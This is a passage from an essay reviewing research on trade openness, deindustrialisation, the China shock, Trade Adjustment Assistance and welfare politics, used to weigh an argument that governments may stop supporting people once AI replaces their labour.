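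Iversen and Cusack also reanalysed data from Geoffrey Garrett, who had argued in *Partisan Politics in the Global Economy* (1998) that open capital markets lead to higher spending where unions and left-wing parties are strong. They made two main changes. Because governments set budgets in advance, they controlled for unexpected growth instead of total growth. They also excluded spending that rises without any new decision, for instance because there are more pensioners. With these changes, the effect Garrett had found disappeared. Iversen and Cusack agreed with him that an open economy can have a large welfare state, but did not think openness was the cause.

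Iversen and Cusack's own explanation is deindustrialisation, by which they mean the loss of jobs in both industry and farming. The share of workers in rich countries with such jobs fell from about 60% in 1962 to about 30% three decades later. They attribute most of the decline to higher productivity and changing demand, and little of it to trade. A dismissed steelworker's skills were worth much less in a shop or an office, and his company pension and health insurance often ended with the job. He could insure against these losses only through the state.

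A study of 15 rich countries from 1961 to 1993 found that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of working-age people employed in industry and farming raised civilian government consumption by about 0.6% of GDP in the long run. The study reports a rise of 0.4% of GDP for cash transfers, although its published coefficients imply nearly 0.7%. It found no lasting effect of trade openness on transfers that could be distinguished from zero, and only a very small negative effect on government consumption.

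They also looked at generosity, measured as the share of GDP spent on transfers divided by the share of the population not working. This is a better guide to what non-workers get than total spending. Generosity rose as industrial and farm jobs disappeared. It rose less where many of the people who lost those jobs ended up not working, presumably because governments cut other programmes to limit total spending.

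This is encouraging evidence about AI, since technology displaced a large part of the workforce and governments responded with more support. But governments had three decades to respond, and most displaced workers could move into other jobs or early retirement. In the United States, private services took on more workers than industry and farming lost. The Scandinavian countries created public jobs, while Germany and France relied heavily on early retirement. If AI mainly replaces office and service workers, it will reduce employment in services, the sector that absorbed displaced workers last time.

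### Foreign customers who pay part of the tax

Epifani and Gancia (2009), in *Openness, Government Size and the Terms of Trade*, agree that open countries have larger governments but give a less flattering explanation. Governments spend almost all their money at home. In 14 countries with suitable data, imports made up about 1% of government consumption, compared with 47% for the economy as a whole. If a government taxes households €100 and spends it on nurses and roads, roughly €46 that would have bought foreign goods goes to domestic workers instead.

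When a tax increase raises wages, the prices of the country's exports rise too. If foreign customers cannot easily find a substitute, they pay part of the tax. Epifani and Gancia give the example of Nokia, then Finland's leading maker of mobile phones. To the extent that its prices reflected high Finnish taxes, its foreign sales helped fund the Finnish welfare state. A country that trades more can pass more of its taxes on to foreigners, so a large government looks cheaper to its own voters.

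Their theory and Rodrik's make different predictions. If more open countries have larger governments because people need insurance against trade shocks, openness should matter most where exports are interchangeable with other countries' goods, because those producers cannot raise prices after a bad year. If the reason is that open countries can shift part of the tax abroad, openness should matter most where exports are distinctive. In data on up to 143 countries from 1950 to 2000, greater openness was associated with larger government only where exports were distinctive.

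Epifani and Gancia also found no positive link between trade openness and government transfers for social security and welfare. So even if more open countries have larger governments, people who live on benefits may not receive more support.

In one model, governments become too large because each ignores the cost to foreign customers. Tax competition has the opposite effect, and both can happen at once. A government may undertax capital that can move abroad and still be able to tax an industry whose foreign customers cannot buy elsewhere.

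### When countries become more open

Comparing countries in a single year and following each country as it opens up to trade can give opposite answers, as in this invented example (all figures are percentages of GDP).

| Country | Openness, 1980 | Social spending, 1980 | Openness, 2000 | Social spending, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 16 | 60 | 15 |
| B | 80 | 20 | 100 | 19 |
| C | 120 | 24 | 140 | 23 |

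In either year, a country with 10 more points of trade openness has social spending one point higher, but every country spent one point less after its own openness rose by 20 points. The change over time is more relevant to premise 2, because the question is what governments do when competition increases. The differences between countries may result from decisions they made decades earlier.

This reversal has occurred in real data. Rodrik found a positive link across more than 100 countries, but in a 1997 study of OECD countries he found that increases in openness went with lower spending. Garrett (2001) found the same contrast within one sample of more than 100 countries. Busemeyer, in *From myth to reality*, notes that scholars kept citing Rodrik as a leading supporter of the compensation hypothesis.

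Busemeyer studied 21 OECD countries from 1980 to 2004. He measured openness as the average of exports and imports rather than their sum, so one of his points equals two on the usual scale. In 1980, countries that were one point more open spent about half a point of GDP more in total and about a fifth of a point more on social programmes. The link weakened during the 1990s, and by 2000 he could no longer detect it.

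He then looked at changes within countries. Ireland's openness rose by about 25 points on his scale between 1987 and 2004. According to his estimates, an increase of that size goes with these reductions in spending:

| Type of spending | Reduction, in points of GDP |
|---|---|
| All public spending | 3.7 |
| Public social spending | 1.9 |
| Cash transfers only | 1.0 |
| Everything except social spending | 1.5 |

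Most countries opened much less than Ireland did. The figures also come from a model of short-term changes. When Busemeyer separated temporary from permanent effects, he found a larger permanent effect on total spending, at 6.5 points, but could not distinguish the permanent effect on social spending from zero.

Recessions can also make short-term changes misleading. Trade usually falls by more than GDP in a recession, while benefit claims rise, so openness and social spending would move in opposite directions even if no government responded to competition. Busemeyer controlled for unemployment and national income, which should remove much of this problem but perhaps not all of it.

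*How Does Globalization Affect the Welfare State?* (Häggqvist, 2020) covers the longest period, with data for 21 countries from 1920 to 2000. Between 1920 and 1948, trade collapsed while social spending grew, and Häggqvist found a slight negative link that could easily be chance. For 1949 to 2000, he estimated how a 10-point rise in openness affected each programme. The last column gives the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if openness had no effect.

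| Programme | Effect of 10 more points of openness, in points of GDP | Probability if there is no true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions | +0.50 | 3% |
| Unemployment benefits | +0.07 | 26% |
| Health | +0.06 | 39% |
| Family and other welfare payments | −0.03 | 93% |
| Education | −0.04 | 77% |
| All social spending | +0.37 | 36% |

Häggqvist describes the overall effect of trade openness on social spending as positive, but only the estimate for pensions is clearly different from zero. That is odd for the compensation hypothesis, since retired people have no job to lose to imports. The share of old people in the population had a much larger effect, with a one-point rise increasing social spending by 1.1 points of GDP.

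### From trade to benefits, step by step

The compensation hypothesis holds only if trade makes the economy less stable, voters respond by wanting more social protection, and governments provide it. Bergh collects evidence against each step.

Soo Yeon Kim (2007) examined 175 countries from 1950 to 2002 and found no significant link between openness and economic volatility. Ursula Dallinger (2013) found less demand for social security in more open countries. One reason may be that people who gain from trade do not need compensation. Cameron Shelton (2007) found that most of the extra spending in open countries did not go to programmes that insure people against risk.

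Busemeyer and Garritzmann (2017) found that globalisation increased people's support for education spending but not for unemployment benefits. They interpret this as a wish to avoid losing a job. Governments did not raise education spending in response. If people react to AI in the same way, a government that followed their preferences would spend more on training, which does little for pensioners or people too ill to work.

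Bergh also concludes that there is very little evidence of the race to the bottom that the efficiency hypothesis predicts, and that the data have on the whole supported the compensation hypothesis somewhat better. He suggests that cause and effect may run the other way, with large welfare states needing open markets.

High taxes and fairly equal wages make services expensive. A Swedish household pays a lot for a haircut, but it can buy clothes made by low-paid workers abroad. Welfare states also tend to specialise in complex products from large companies, which need foreign buyers. A government with generous benefits therefore has good reason to stay open to trade. Bergh offers this as a hypothesis to test, but it would explain why trade openness and generous benefits go together even if no voters had asked for insurance.

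### What 1,182 estimates add up to

The results conflict so much that anyone can find a study to support either hypothesis. A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies, gives a fairer picture. The largest on this subject covers 1,182 estimates of how economic openness affects government spending, drawn from 79 articles published in peer-reviewed journals before October 2018. It excludes work on tax revenue, including Cameron's original article.

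The studies used different units, so their estimates are not directly comparable. The meta-analysis converts each one into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Imagine removing from both openness and spending everything that the other variables in a study can predict, such as income, unemployment and the age of the population. The partial correlation describes how closely the remainders move together. The formula is

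*r* = *t* / √(*t*² + *df*)

Here *t* is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities the researcher estimated. A study with a *t* of −2 and 400 degrees of freedom has a partial correlation of −2/√404, or about −0.1.

Journals may prefer striking results, which would distort the average. There is a way to check. A small, imprecise study can reach statistical significance only with a large estimate. If journals reject studies without significant results, the imprecise studies that remain will have larger estimates than the precise ones. The test fits this equation to all the estimates, giving more weight to precise ones:

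*r* = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error of *r*)

If there is no such selection, β₁ should be zero. β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find.

β₁ was positive, so journals had somewhat favoured results that support the compensation hypothesis. The bias was small. Before correction, the average effect of openness on spending was positive but very small. After correction, it was indistinguishable from zero.

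That average combines different kinds of spending, openness and countries. A second step estimates how the results vary across them, and its main predictions are as follows.

| What the studies compare | Predicted partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Trade and total spending, rich countries | −0.05 |
| Trade and social spending, rich countries | −0.10 |
| Changes in trade and changes in total spending, rich countries | −0.16 |
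| Trade and total spending, developing countries | +0.07 |

Social spending was the only category for which the estimated effect of openness was clearly lower than for total spending, as the efficiency hypothesis predicts. Estimates were more positive in studies that measured financial openness instead of trade, which fits poorly with the view that mobile capital is the main threat. Estimates were also more positive in economics journals than in other journals.

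A partial correlation of −0.1 means that openness accounts for about 1% (0.1 squared) of the variation in social spending that the other variables leave unexplained, not that it cuts spending by 10%. Suppose this unexplained part of social spending typically varies by 2 points of GDP, and the corresponding part of openness by 10 points. Then 10 more points of openness would go with 0.2 points of GDP less social spending. For a government that spends 20% of GDP on social programmes, that is one-hundredth of the spending. Busemeyer's short-term estimate for the same increase, converted to the usual scale, is just under 0.4 points.

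Premise 2 therefore has some support in rich countries, but the effect is small. Ageing and the loss of industrial jobs have had a much larger influence on social spending, and both have increased it.

### Poorer countries

The insurance argument is more plausible in poorer countries. Many of them export a few raw materials with volatile prices, whereas rich countries mostly trade similar manufactured goods with each other. Iversen and Cusack acknowledge this and limit their criticism to rich democracies. In the meta-analysis, openness was associated with slightly higher total spending in developing countries. But the correlation is lower for social spending than for total spending, and if that gap is the same in developing countries as in rich ones, the meta-analysis's additive model predicts a correlation with social spending of only about +0.02.

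Nita Rudra (2002), in *Globalization and the Decline of the Welfare State in Less-Developed Countries*, explains why workers in poor countries might not get compensation even when they need it. She studied 53 developing countries from 1972 to 1995, when their governments devoted less to social welfare as trade grew. Although trade should in theory help workers there by increasing demand for cheap labour, most of the new jobs were low-skilled, and a large surplus of people without regular work could fill them. Employers could replace anyone who went on strike, so unions remained weak and could not press governments for benefits.

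Rudra measured workers' potential power as the ratio of skilled to low-skilled workers, divided by the amount of surplus labour. In countries where this number was low, greater trade openness was associated with lower spending on social security and welfare. Pessimists fear a similar mechanism from AI, which could create surplus labour in rich countries. However, rich countries already have pension systems and established unions, which many developing countries lacked.

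*Globalization, Domestic Politics, and Social Spending in Latin America* (Robert Kaufman and Alex Segura-Ubiergo, 2001) found that greater trade openness was associated with lower social spending in 14 countries from 1973 to 1997. The reductions were in social security, mostly pensions, while spending on health and education did not fall. Like the meta-analysis, this suggests that governments cut transfers before they cut services that make workers more productive.

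The poorest non-workers did not necessarily lose most. Latin American pension schemes mainly covered civil servants and employees of registered companies, so many old people who had worked on farms or in the street had no pension to lose. Children from poor families gained more from clinics and primary schools.

Later studies outside rich countries have had mixed results. Häggqvist cites a study of 17 Latin American countries in which trade openness was associated with slightly more spending on health and education from 1990 to 2000, and less from 2001 to 2012. Another study, of Asian countries outside the OECD from 2000 to 2014, found no effect on social spending.

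Political systems may explain some of the variation. Nooruddin and Simmons (2009), whose work Bergh summarises, found that democracies respond to greater openness by spending more and dictatorships by spending less. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size*, which covers 143 countries from 2000 to 2016, combines this with Rodrik's point about risk. It found that openness was associated with larger government only in democracies with volatile export prices.

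Lack of money probably did not cause the cuts that did occur after 1989, since trade was by then helping many developing countries collect more tax. Rudra's explanation, that people without regular work had too little political power, fits better. It is more relevant to premise 3, which concerns politics, than to premise 2.

### What these comparisons cannot show

A race to the bottom could happen without showing up in most of these regressions. Suppose 20 governments each cut social spending by two percentage points of GDP because the others are doing it. The differences between them stay the same. Many researchers also remove changes common to all countries in a given year, to separate the effect of trade from that of an oil crisis or a world recession, and this removes the two-point cut as well. To detect the race, they would have to test whether one country's benefits respond to benefits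 elsewhere, as researchers on tax competition have done with tax rates.

Openness to trade is also a poor measure of the competition in premise 1. A country can export a lot without offering low taxes to foreign companies, and a tax haven can attract profits without trading many goods. Losing revenue to tax competition may lead governments to cut benefits even if trading more does not.

As Allan and Scruggs pointed out, social spending can rise while each person's benefit falls. Controls for unemployment and age reduce this problem but do not capture coverage, duration or conditions. David Brady and colleagues (2005) studied 17 rich democracies from 1975 to 2001 and found no clear link between trade openness and social spending. But greater openness was associated with higher scores on an index of entitlements, which measured coverage, eligibility and replacement rates for unemployment, sickness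 and pensions. This suggests that the weak results for spending do not hide large cuts in entitlements, at least up to 2001.

The estimates also come from economies where most people who wanted a job had one. In Häggqvist's data, unemployment averages 5.2% and never exceeds 24.2%. No country in the regressions had to support a much larger non-working population from shrinking total wages.

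## What people who lost work to trade received

Premise 3 is that people who lose their work cannot win compensation through politics. The surge of Chinese imports into the United States is a better test of this than national spending totals, which don't show who received the money. The imports hurt some towns badly and barely affected others, and economists have measured both the income people lost and the benefits they received.

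### Comparing 722 local economies

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. Between 1991 and 2007, Chinese products went from 0.6% to 4.6% of American spending on goods, but zones differed greatly in how much they competed with those products. To measure a zone's exposure, they calculated the following for each manufacturing industry and added up the results:

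(zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ number of workers in the zone

Suppose furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, and a zone with 100,000 workers has 2% of the country's furniture jobs. The zone's share of the import growth is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, so its exposure from furniture is $2,000 per worker. The median zone's total exposure grew by $2,110 per worker between 2000 and 2007, scaled up to a ten-year rate.

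Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product. American factories may then hire too, which would hide some of the damage. Autor and his co-authors therefore used only the part of import growth that they could predict from China's sales of the same products to eight other rich countries. This mostly captures changes in China, such as rising productivity and its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. They could not entirely rule out that automation had weakened the same industries in all the rich countries at once. The method compares zones with each other, so it cannot measure the total loss for the country.

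Each extra $1,000 of import exposure per worker lowered household wage income by $549 a year per working-age adult. A separate calculation based on jobs and pay gives a similar loss of $487. About two-thirds of the $487 came from people no longer working. The rest came from lower pay, almost entirely in jobs outside manufacturing, where former factory workers were looking for work. A shop assistant who kept her job could therefore lose income too, and programmes for displaced workers would pay her nothing.

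### What replaced the lost wages

Government transfers rose by $58 per resident for the same $1,000 of exposure. Residents include children and pensioners, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the $549 in lost wages. About two-thirds of Americans are of working age, so $58 per resident is roughly $87 per working-age adult, or 16% of the lost wages. *Trade and Inequality in Europe and the United States*, by Dorn, gives a similar figure of about 15% of lost income.

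| Programme | Extra dollars per resident | Roughly, per working-age adult |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 | 27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | 10.00 | 15 |
| Social Security disability insurance | 8.40 | 13 |
| Federal income assistance, including food aid | 7.20 | 11 |
| Education and training assistance | 3.71 | 6 |
| Unemployment benefits | 3.42 | 5 |
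| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Everything else | 6.50 | 10 |
| All transfers | 57.73 | 87 |

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, provided 23 cents. Disability insurance provided more than 30 times as much. The estimates for TAA, unemployment benefits and medical benefits are too imprecise to rule out zero, but TAA would be a tiny part of the total even if its true figure were much larger.

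Even 16% overstates the compensation. Medical benefits go to doctors and hospitals, so they don't help a family pay the rent. Some of the extra retirement pensions went to people who claimed early the pensions they had already earned, and Americans who claim before the full pension age receive a smaller monthly payment for life. Disability insurance is more substantial and usually lasts until retirement or death, but it goes only to people whom officials judge medically unable to work.

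### How long the losses lasted

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) examines whether places exposed to Chinese imports recovered once China's share of the American market began growing more slowly, around 2010. They had not recovered by 2019. Import competition had reduced manufacturing employment by 1.54% of the working-age population. Other industries had absorbed very little of that loss, and 86% of it appeared as a lower overall employment rate.

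Income per head grew by 1.8 percentage points less between 2000 and 2019 in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Transfers stayed higher in exposed places, mostly because of Social Security and Medicare. Means-tested programmes for poor households hardly responded, although the 2013 study had found some increase in federal income assistance up to 2007. One likely reason is that since 1996 the federal government has funded cash welfare for families through a fixed grant to each state, which doesn't grow when more families become poor.

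Places with more graduates did better. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, two zones in North Carolina, were among the 5% most exposed to trade in the country. In 2000, 43% of working-age people in North Hickory had a manufacturing job and 16% had a degree, compared with 17% and 34% in Raleigh-Cary. Across the country, the lasting fall in employment was concentrated in places like North Hickory, with many manufacturing jobs and few graduates. In zones with more graduates, some people moved away, and the employment rate eventually rose.

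An area's recovery can also hide lasting losses among its original workers. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individual workers and found that employment in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but that young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled nearly all the new positions. Most of the original workers stayed in the same towns and in the labour market, although the area figures had suggested that most displaced workers stopped working for good. Their earnings never fully recovered. Because they stayed in the labour market, many of them would never have qualified for the disability and retirement benefits that made up so much of the compensation.

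### The programme for displaced workers

Congress created TAA in 1962 and had served more than five million workers through it since 1974, according to *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024). To qualify, a group of workers, or a union or company on their behalf, had to persuade the Department of Labor that foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to their layoffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the benefits, which were generous by American standards:

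- The programme paid for training and help in finding a job.
- Workers in training who had used up their unemployment insurance continued to receive the same weekly amount, for up to 130 weeks in total.
- Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job received half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $50,000 to $38,000 would get $6,000 a year and reach the limit after 20 months.

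The programme seems to have helped the people who got in. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared similar workers who were accepted or refused by luck, because some government investigators approved more petitions than others. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

Congress usually renewed TAA together with laws that opened the country to trade. In 2015 it renewed the programme with an end date and made it easier for the president to conclude trade agreements. The first cuts came in July 2021, when service workers lost eligibility. So did most workers whose employers had moved production to a country without a free trade agreement with the United States, such as China. Workers in this second group could still apply on other grounds, such as competition from imports. Roll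 Call's *Democrats, Republicans take recess as workers' trade aid shrinks* (2021) describes a dispute between the parties over the conditions for renewal. The House of Representatives twice passed bills to extend the programme, but neither extension became law, and the Department of Labor stopped accepting new groups of workers on 1 July 2022.

Nearly 200,000 workers have since filed petitions that the department cannot decide, according to *Sánchez introduces bill to renew Trade Adjustment Assistance, help displaced workers* (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez's bill would restore the programme for seven years. The AFL-CIO, the main union federation, supports it, and all 29 of its sponsors are Democrats. The bill went to committee in March and was still there in September 2026, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (LegiScan, 2026).

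The timing suggests that supporters of open markets backed TAA partly to win votes for trade agreements. Once Congress had lost interest in new agreements, they had less reason to support it. This is a poor precedent for AI, because a company can usually replace staff with software without a legislature's approval, so displaced workers have no comparable vote to bargain over.

### Better insurance in Denmark

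Denmark lets employers dismiss workers almost as easily as the United States does, but it supports them much better afterwards. *Workers Beneath the Floodgates* (Utar, 2016) studied what happened when the EU removed its import quotas on Chinese textiles and clothing, mainly in 2002 and 2005. Utar compared employees of Danish firms that made the protected products with other workers in the same industry, and followed them from job to job until 2010.

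Over nine years, the exposed workers lost a total of 89% of one year's pay, or about 10% a year. University graduates recovered completely, but workers with only a high-school education lost 143% of a year's pay. Secretaries and machine operators lost similar amounts of working time at the exposed firms. After a decade, a typical secretary had made up her losses, but a typical operator was still a full year's pay behind. Most operators could find service jobs but had trouble keeping them because their skills were specific to factories.

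The Danish workers therefore lost a serious amount of earnings but much less income. Transfers largely covered the lost earnings, according to Utar's own summary, which The Unassuming Economist's *You are needed but not your skills* reprints. Danish unemployment insurance at the time paid up to 90% of former earnings, with a cap, for as long as four years. So a government can let imports in and still replace most of what workers lose. The comparison with 16% in the United States is rough, because Utar followed individuals in one industry while the American figure covers everyone in an area, but the gap is wide and Danish exposure to China doesn't explain it.

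Germany had the additional advantage that its exports to China grew about as fast as its imports, helped by Chinese demand for cars and machinery, whereas American exports lagged far behind (Dorn and Levell, *Labour market impacts of the China shock*). New export jobs could therefore replace some of the lost ones, but German workers in the exposed industries still fell behind similar workers elsewhere.

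### Payments that need no vote

Nearly all the compensation in both the United States and Denmark was automatic. Existing law entitled people to benefits if they met certain conditions, so spending rose when more people qualified, without politicians having to notice the shock or agree on a response. Danish workers received much more than American workers mainly because Danish voters and unions had won generous insurance decades before Chinese textile imports became a concern.

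Premise 3 is mostly about new commitments, which a legislature has to vote for after the damage has begun. The American record on such commitments is mixed. Congress added wage insurance and help with health premiums to TAA in 2002, opened the program to service workers in 2009, and later let it lapse. These concessions were real but tiny compared with the losses.

Congress acted very differently when unemployment rose everywhere at once. After the 2008 financial crisis, it extended unemployment benefits to up to 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed workplaces, the Senate voted 96–0 for a package that added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, enough to give many low-paid people more than they had earned at work. Both measures were temporary, and the $600 supplement ended at the end of July.

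So people who lose work can win generous support quickly if they are numerous, live in every constituency and are clearly not to blame. Job losses from AI might meet these conditions. But if AI mostly leads employers to hire fewer people, the losses will build up slowly and be hard to tell from ordinary bad luck in the job market. They would then be more like the China shock than the pandemic.

### How exposed people vote

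Under the compensation hypothesis, exposed workers want more social protection and vote for it. Stefanie Walter (2010) tested this on Swiss survey data in *Globalization and the Welfare State*. She found that people whose jobs made them likely losers from globalisation felt less secure, people who felt less secure were more likely to want a larger welfare state, and those who wanted one were more likely to vote for the Social Democrats. This contradicts premise 3 on demand for welfare, but it doesn't show that the Social Democrats won or raised anyone's benefits.

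In Western Europe, voters in regions with larger shocks from Chinese imports moved towards nationalist and radical-right parties, and towards the right in general. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2018) report this in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, which studied election results in 15 countries from 1988 to 2007 and measured regional exposure to these imports much as the American studies do. Dorn and Levell report the same tendency in their review of research on Europe and the United States.

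The two findings are compatible. Walter studied effects that work through personal insecurity, while Colantone and Stanig measured the overall shift in votes and found that people responded to what happened to their region as well as to themselves. A vote for a nationalist party isn't always a vote against benefits. After Poland's Law and Justice party took office in 2015, it introduced a large child benefit and lowered the retirement age. But nationalist parties mainly promise protection from imports and immigrants, and tariffs don't help people who have already stopped working.

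James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall (2015) found in *How Legislators Respond to Localized Economic Shocks* that members of the US Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports became more protectionist in their votes on trade bills. Their votes on all other bills, including those on benefits, did not change, and they were no less likely to be re-elected. The United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, but Dorn notes that these failed to bring back jobs. Dorn and Levell argue that aid to displaced workers and depressed areas would help more than tariffs.

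Politicians have an electoral reason to compensate people who lose work to trade. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), Yotam Margalit found that President George W. Bush lost more votes in 2004 where foreign competition had eliminated more jobs, but that the effect was smaller where the government had approved more of those workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). In Denmark, Etzerodt found that the governing right-wing bloc lost votes locally because a shipyard closed. People involved in helping the workers blamed the central government for giving no assistance. In the United States, the electoral penalty was evidently too small to preserve TAA.

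### Turnout and unions

Poorer people vote less, and there is good evidence that this affects what governments spend. In *Electoral and Policy Consequences of Voter Turnout* (2013), Anthony Fowler studied Australia's introduction of compulsory voting in the early twentieth century. Before then, wealthier citizens had been much more likely to vote. Compulsory voting raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's share of the vote by 7 to 10 points. Australia's pension spending then rose compared with that of other rich countries. The pension result comes from a single country, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

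Unions are less reliable allies of people without work. David Rueda (2005) argued in *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies* that left-wing parties put employees with secure jobs first. He found that left-wing governments strengthened protection against dismissal but did not spend more on training and job programmes for the unemployed. Denmark and Sweden partly overcome this conflict because unions there run most of the unemployment insurance funds, so they have a reason to keep members who lose their jobs. Even so, Danish unions could not stop parliament from halving the duration of benefits in 2010.

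### Which benefits governments cut

In 1994, Denmark let people claim unemployment insurance for seven years. Reforms cut this to four years by 1999 and to two under the 2010 law. Sweden lowered its replacement rate from 90% to 80% in 1993, during a severe banking crisis, and briefly to 75% in 1996. Most of the rich countries that Allan and Scruggs studied also cut their rates. In the United States, several states pay benefits for fewer than the traditional 26 weeks. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, would make 26 weeks the national minimum.

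Pensions fell more slowly than unemployment benefits, and the cuts usually applied to people who had not yet retired. In Germany, the standard pension after 45 years on average wages fell from about 53% of average earnings in 2000 to about 48% in 2018, before income tax but after social contributions. Parliament then set 48% as a floor, which it has since extended to 2031. The Hartz reforms, by contrast, had roughly halved the benefit of a typical single person in long-term unemployment within one year.

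Age affected benefits even among the German unemployed. A reform that took effect in 2006 cut the maximum duration of unemployment insurance for older workers from 32 months to 18. Two years later, after protests that people who had paid in for decades deserved more, parliament raised it to 24 months for those aged 58 and over. The long-term unemployed, whose benefits had fallen further, received nothing comparable.

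The contrast between support for pensioners and for unemployed people is clearest in Britain. Between 2010–11 and 2019–20, Britain raised the basic state pension from £97.65 to £129.20 a week (32%), under a promise to match the highest of price growth, wage growth and 2.5%. It raised the standard unemployment benefit for adults from £65.45 to £73.10 (12%) and froze it for the last four of those years. Prices rose by about a fifth, so pensioners gained about 10% in real terms and unemployed people lost about 7%, although the same governments set both rates under the same budget pressure.

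### Pensioners as a counterexample

Pensioners don't work, and they have kept most of their benefits for decades. This is the best evidence against any claim that people lose political power as soon as employers no longer need them. Pensioners have political influence partly because there are many of them and they vote at high rates. In the 2020 American presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the US Census Bureau. Voters of all ages also accept that pensioners have a moral claim to support, because most pensioners paid contributions for decades and nearly everyone expects to become a pensioner.

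Pensioners' votes do not always prevent cuts. After 2010, Greece repeatedly cut pensions that people were already receiving, because its lenders demanded savings and it could not borrow elsewhere. Denmark and Germany have raised the pension age, which reduces what future pensioners will receive but does not affect current ones.

People who lose work to AI might gain as much political power as pensioners if they became as numerous and as likely to vote. But they would start without the record of contributions that makes pensions feel earned, especially if they had never found a first job. Pensioners might not support them either, since both groups would depend on the same budget.

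Losing work also reduces pensions later. A German worker earns one pension point for each year on average wages, but none for a year on basic assistance. Someone who spends 10 of 45 years on assistance therefore gets a pension 22% lower than a colleague who worked all 45, even if parliament never cuts pensions.

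## Whether states support people because they need them

Premise 4 of the pessimistic argument is that governments will lose their reason to support people once AI can do the work and the fighting. Strategic rivalry could add to the pressure to cut support, since a government that kept paying might fall behind rivals that did not. Pensioners have kept most of their benefits, but in countries where most other adults still work, pay taxes and could serve in an army.

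### Competition between kinds of state

*Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), gives the most formal version of the argument. In their model, technology determines which kinds of state are possible. These kinds differ in welfare, meaning how well their people live, and in competitiveness, meaning how well they withstand war and economic pressure from other states. Rivals conquer the least competitive states or force them to change, so governments can choose only among kinds competitive enough to last.

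One of their examples is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was effective but scarce, so a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

A new technology can also lower welfare, even when it makes a better life possible. These invented scores show how.

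| Kind of state | Competitiveness | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, educated and well-supported population | 10 | 8 |
| Before AI, rich elite and poor population | 4 | 3 |
| With AI, generous support | 14 | 10 |
| With AI, little support | 18 | 4 |

Suppose a state survives only if its competitiveness is within three points of the strongest state's. Before AI, only the state that supports its people generously survives, and welfare is 8. With AI, a state needs at least 15 points to survive. The generous state has 14, so only the state that gives little support survives, and welfare falls to 4. But if states can survive up to five points behind the strongest, the generous state survives too, and welfare can rise to 10. The result depends on how much competitiveness a state loses by being generous, and on how far it can fall behind its rivals and still survive.

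Some evidence supports the competitive part of this model. *Technological Change and the International System* found in two centuries of data that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states, and that policies to speed up adoption were related to fears of international competition. This supports the idea that rivalry will push governments to adopt AI faster, but it does not show that rivalry eliminates generous states.

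*War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the related idea that foreign threats make rulers take more from their populations. In its model, rulers always have rivals at home and therefore take as much as they can, whether or not they have enemies abroad. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, so if competition selects for states that neglect their people, it will probably have to do so through governments' fear of falling behind.

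### What governments need from their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that elections give people a visible form of control over governments, but that governments' dependence on people may matter even more. In the paper's account, a government that lives on taxes from work gains by keeping its workers educated and productive. Governments also need soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders. And they need most people to obey the law and pay their taxes willingly, because they can't force everyone all the time.

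AI could make states need their people less. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated surveillance and weapons could replace much of the police and the army. AI could also draft laws and run public administration. Governments would have good reasons to allow this, including lower costs and the fear that a rival state would do it first.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing political influence from losing income. People might live well on investments or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) for some time after losing their influence. However, paying them out of taxes on AI would make them more dependent on the state at a time when the state needed them less. A benefit that looks generous could therefore be insecure, which matters if it is meant to last a lifetime.

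Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think governments and companies care about ordinary people because those people bring in money or can remove the powerful through votes or revolt. AI that could replace all labour would eliminate the first reason and weaken the second. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than countries without them.

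Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. Corporate tax provided 11.5% of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia has got as much as 75%. The "intelligence curse" would be taking hold if AI companies came to provide a share as large as oil does in those two countries. Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and still needs some people to extract it. They also argue that a country that taxed AI to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that did not.

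Taken together, the argument makes four claims:

1. Governments have supported people largely because those people were useful or could threaten them.
2. AI can replace people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. AI also makes it easier to govern people without their consent.
4. Rivalry punishes governments that keep paying for people they do not need.

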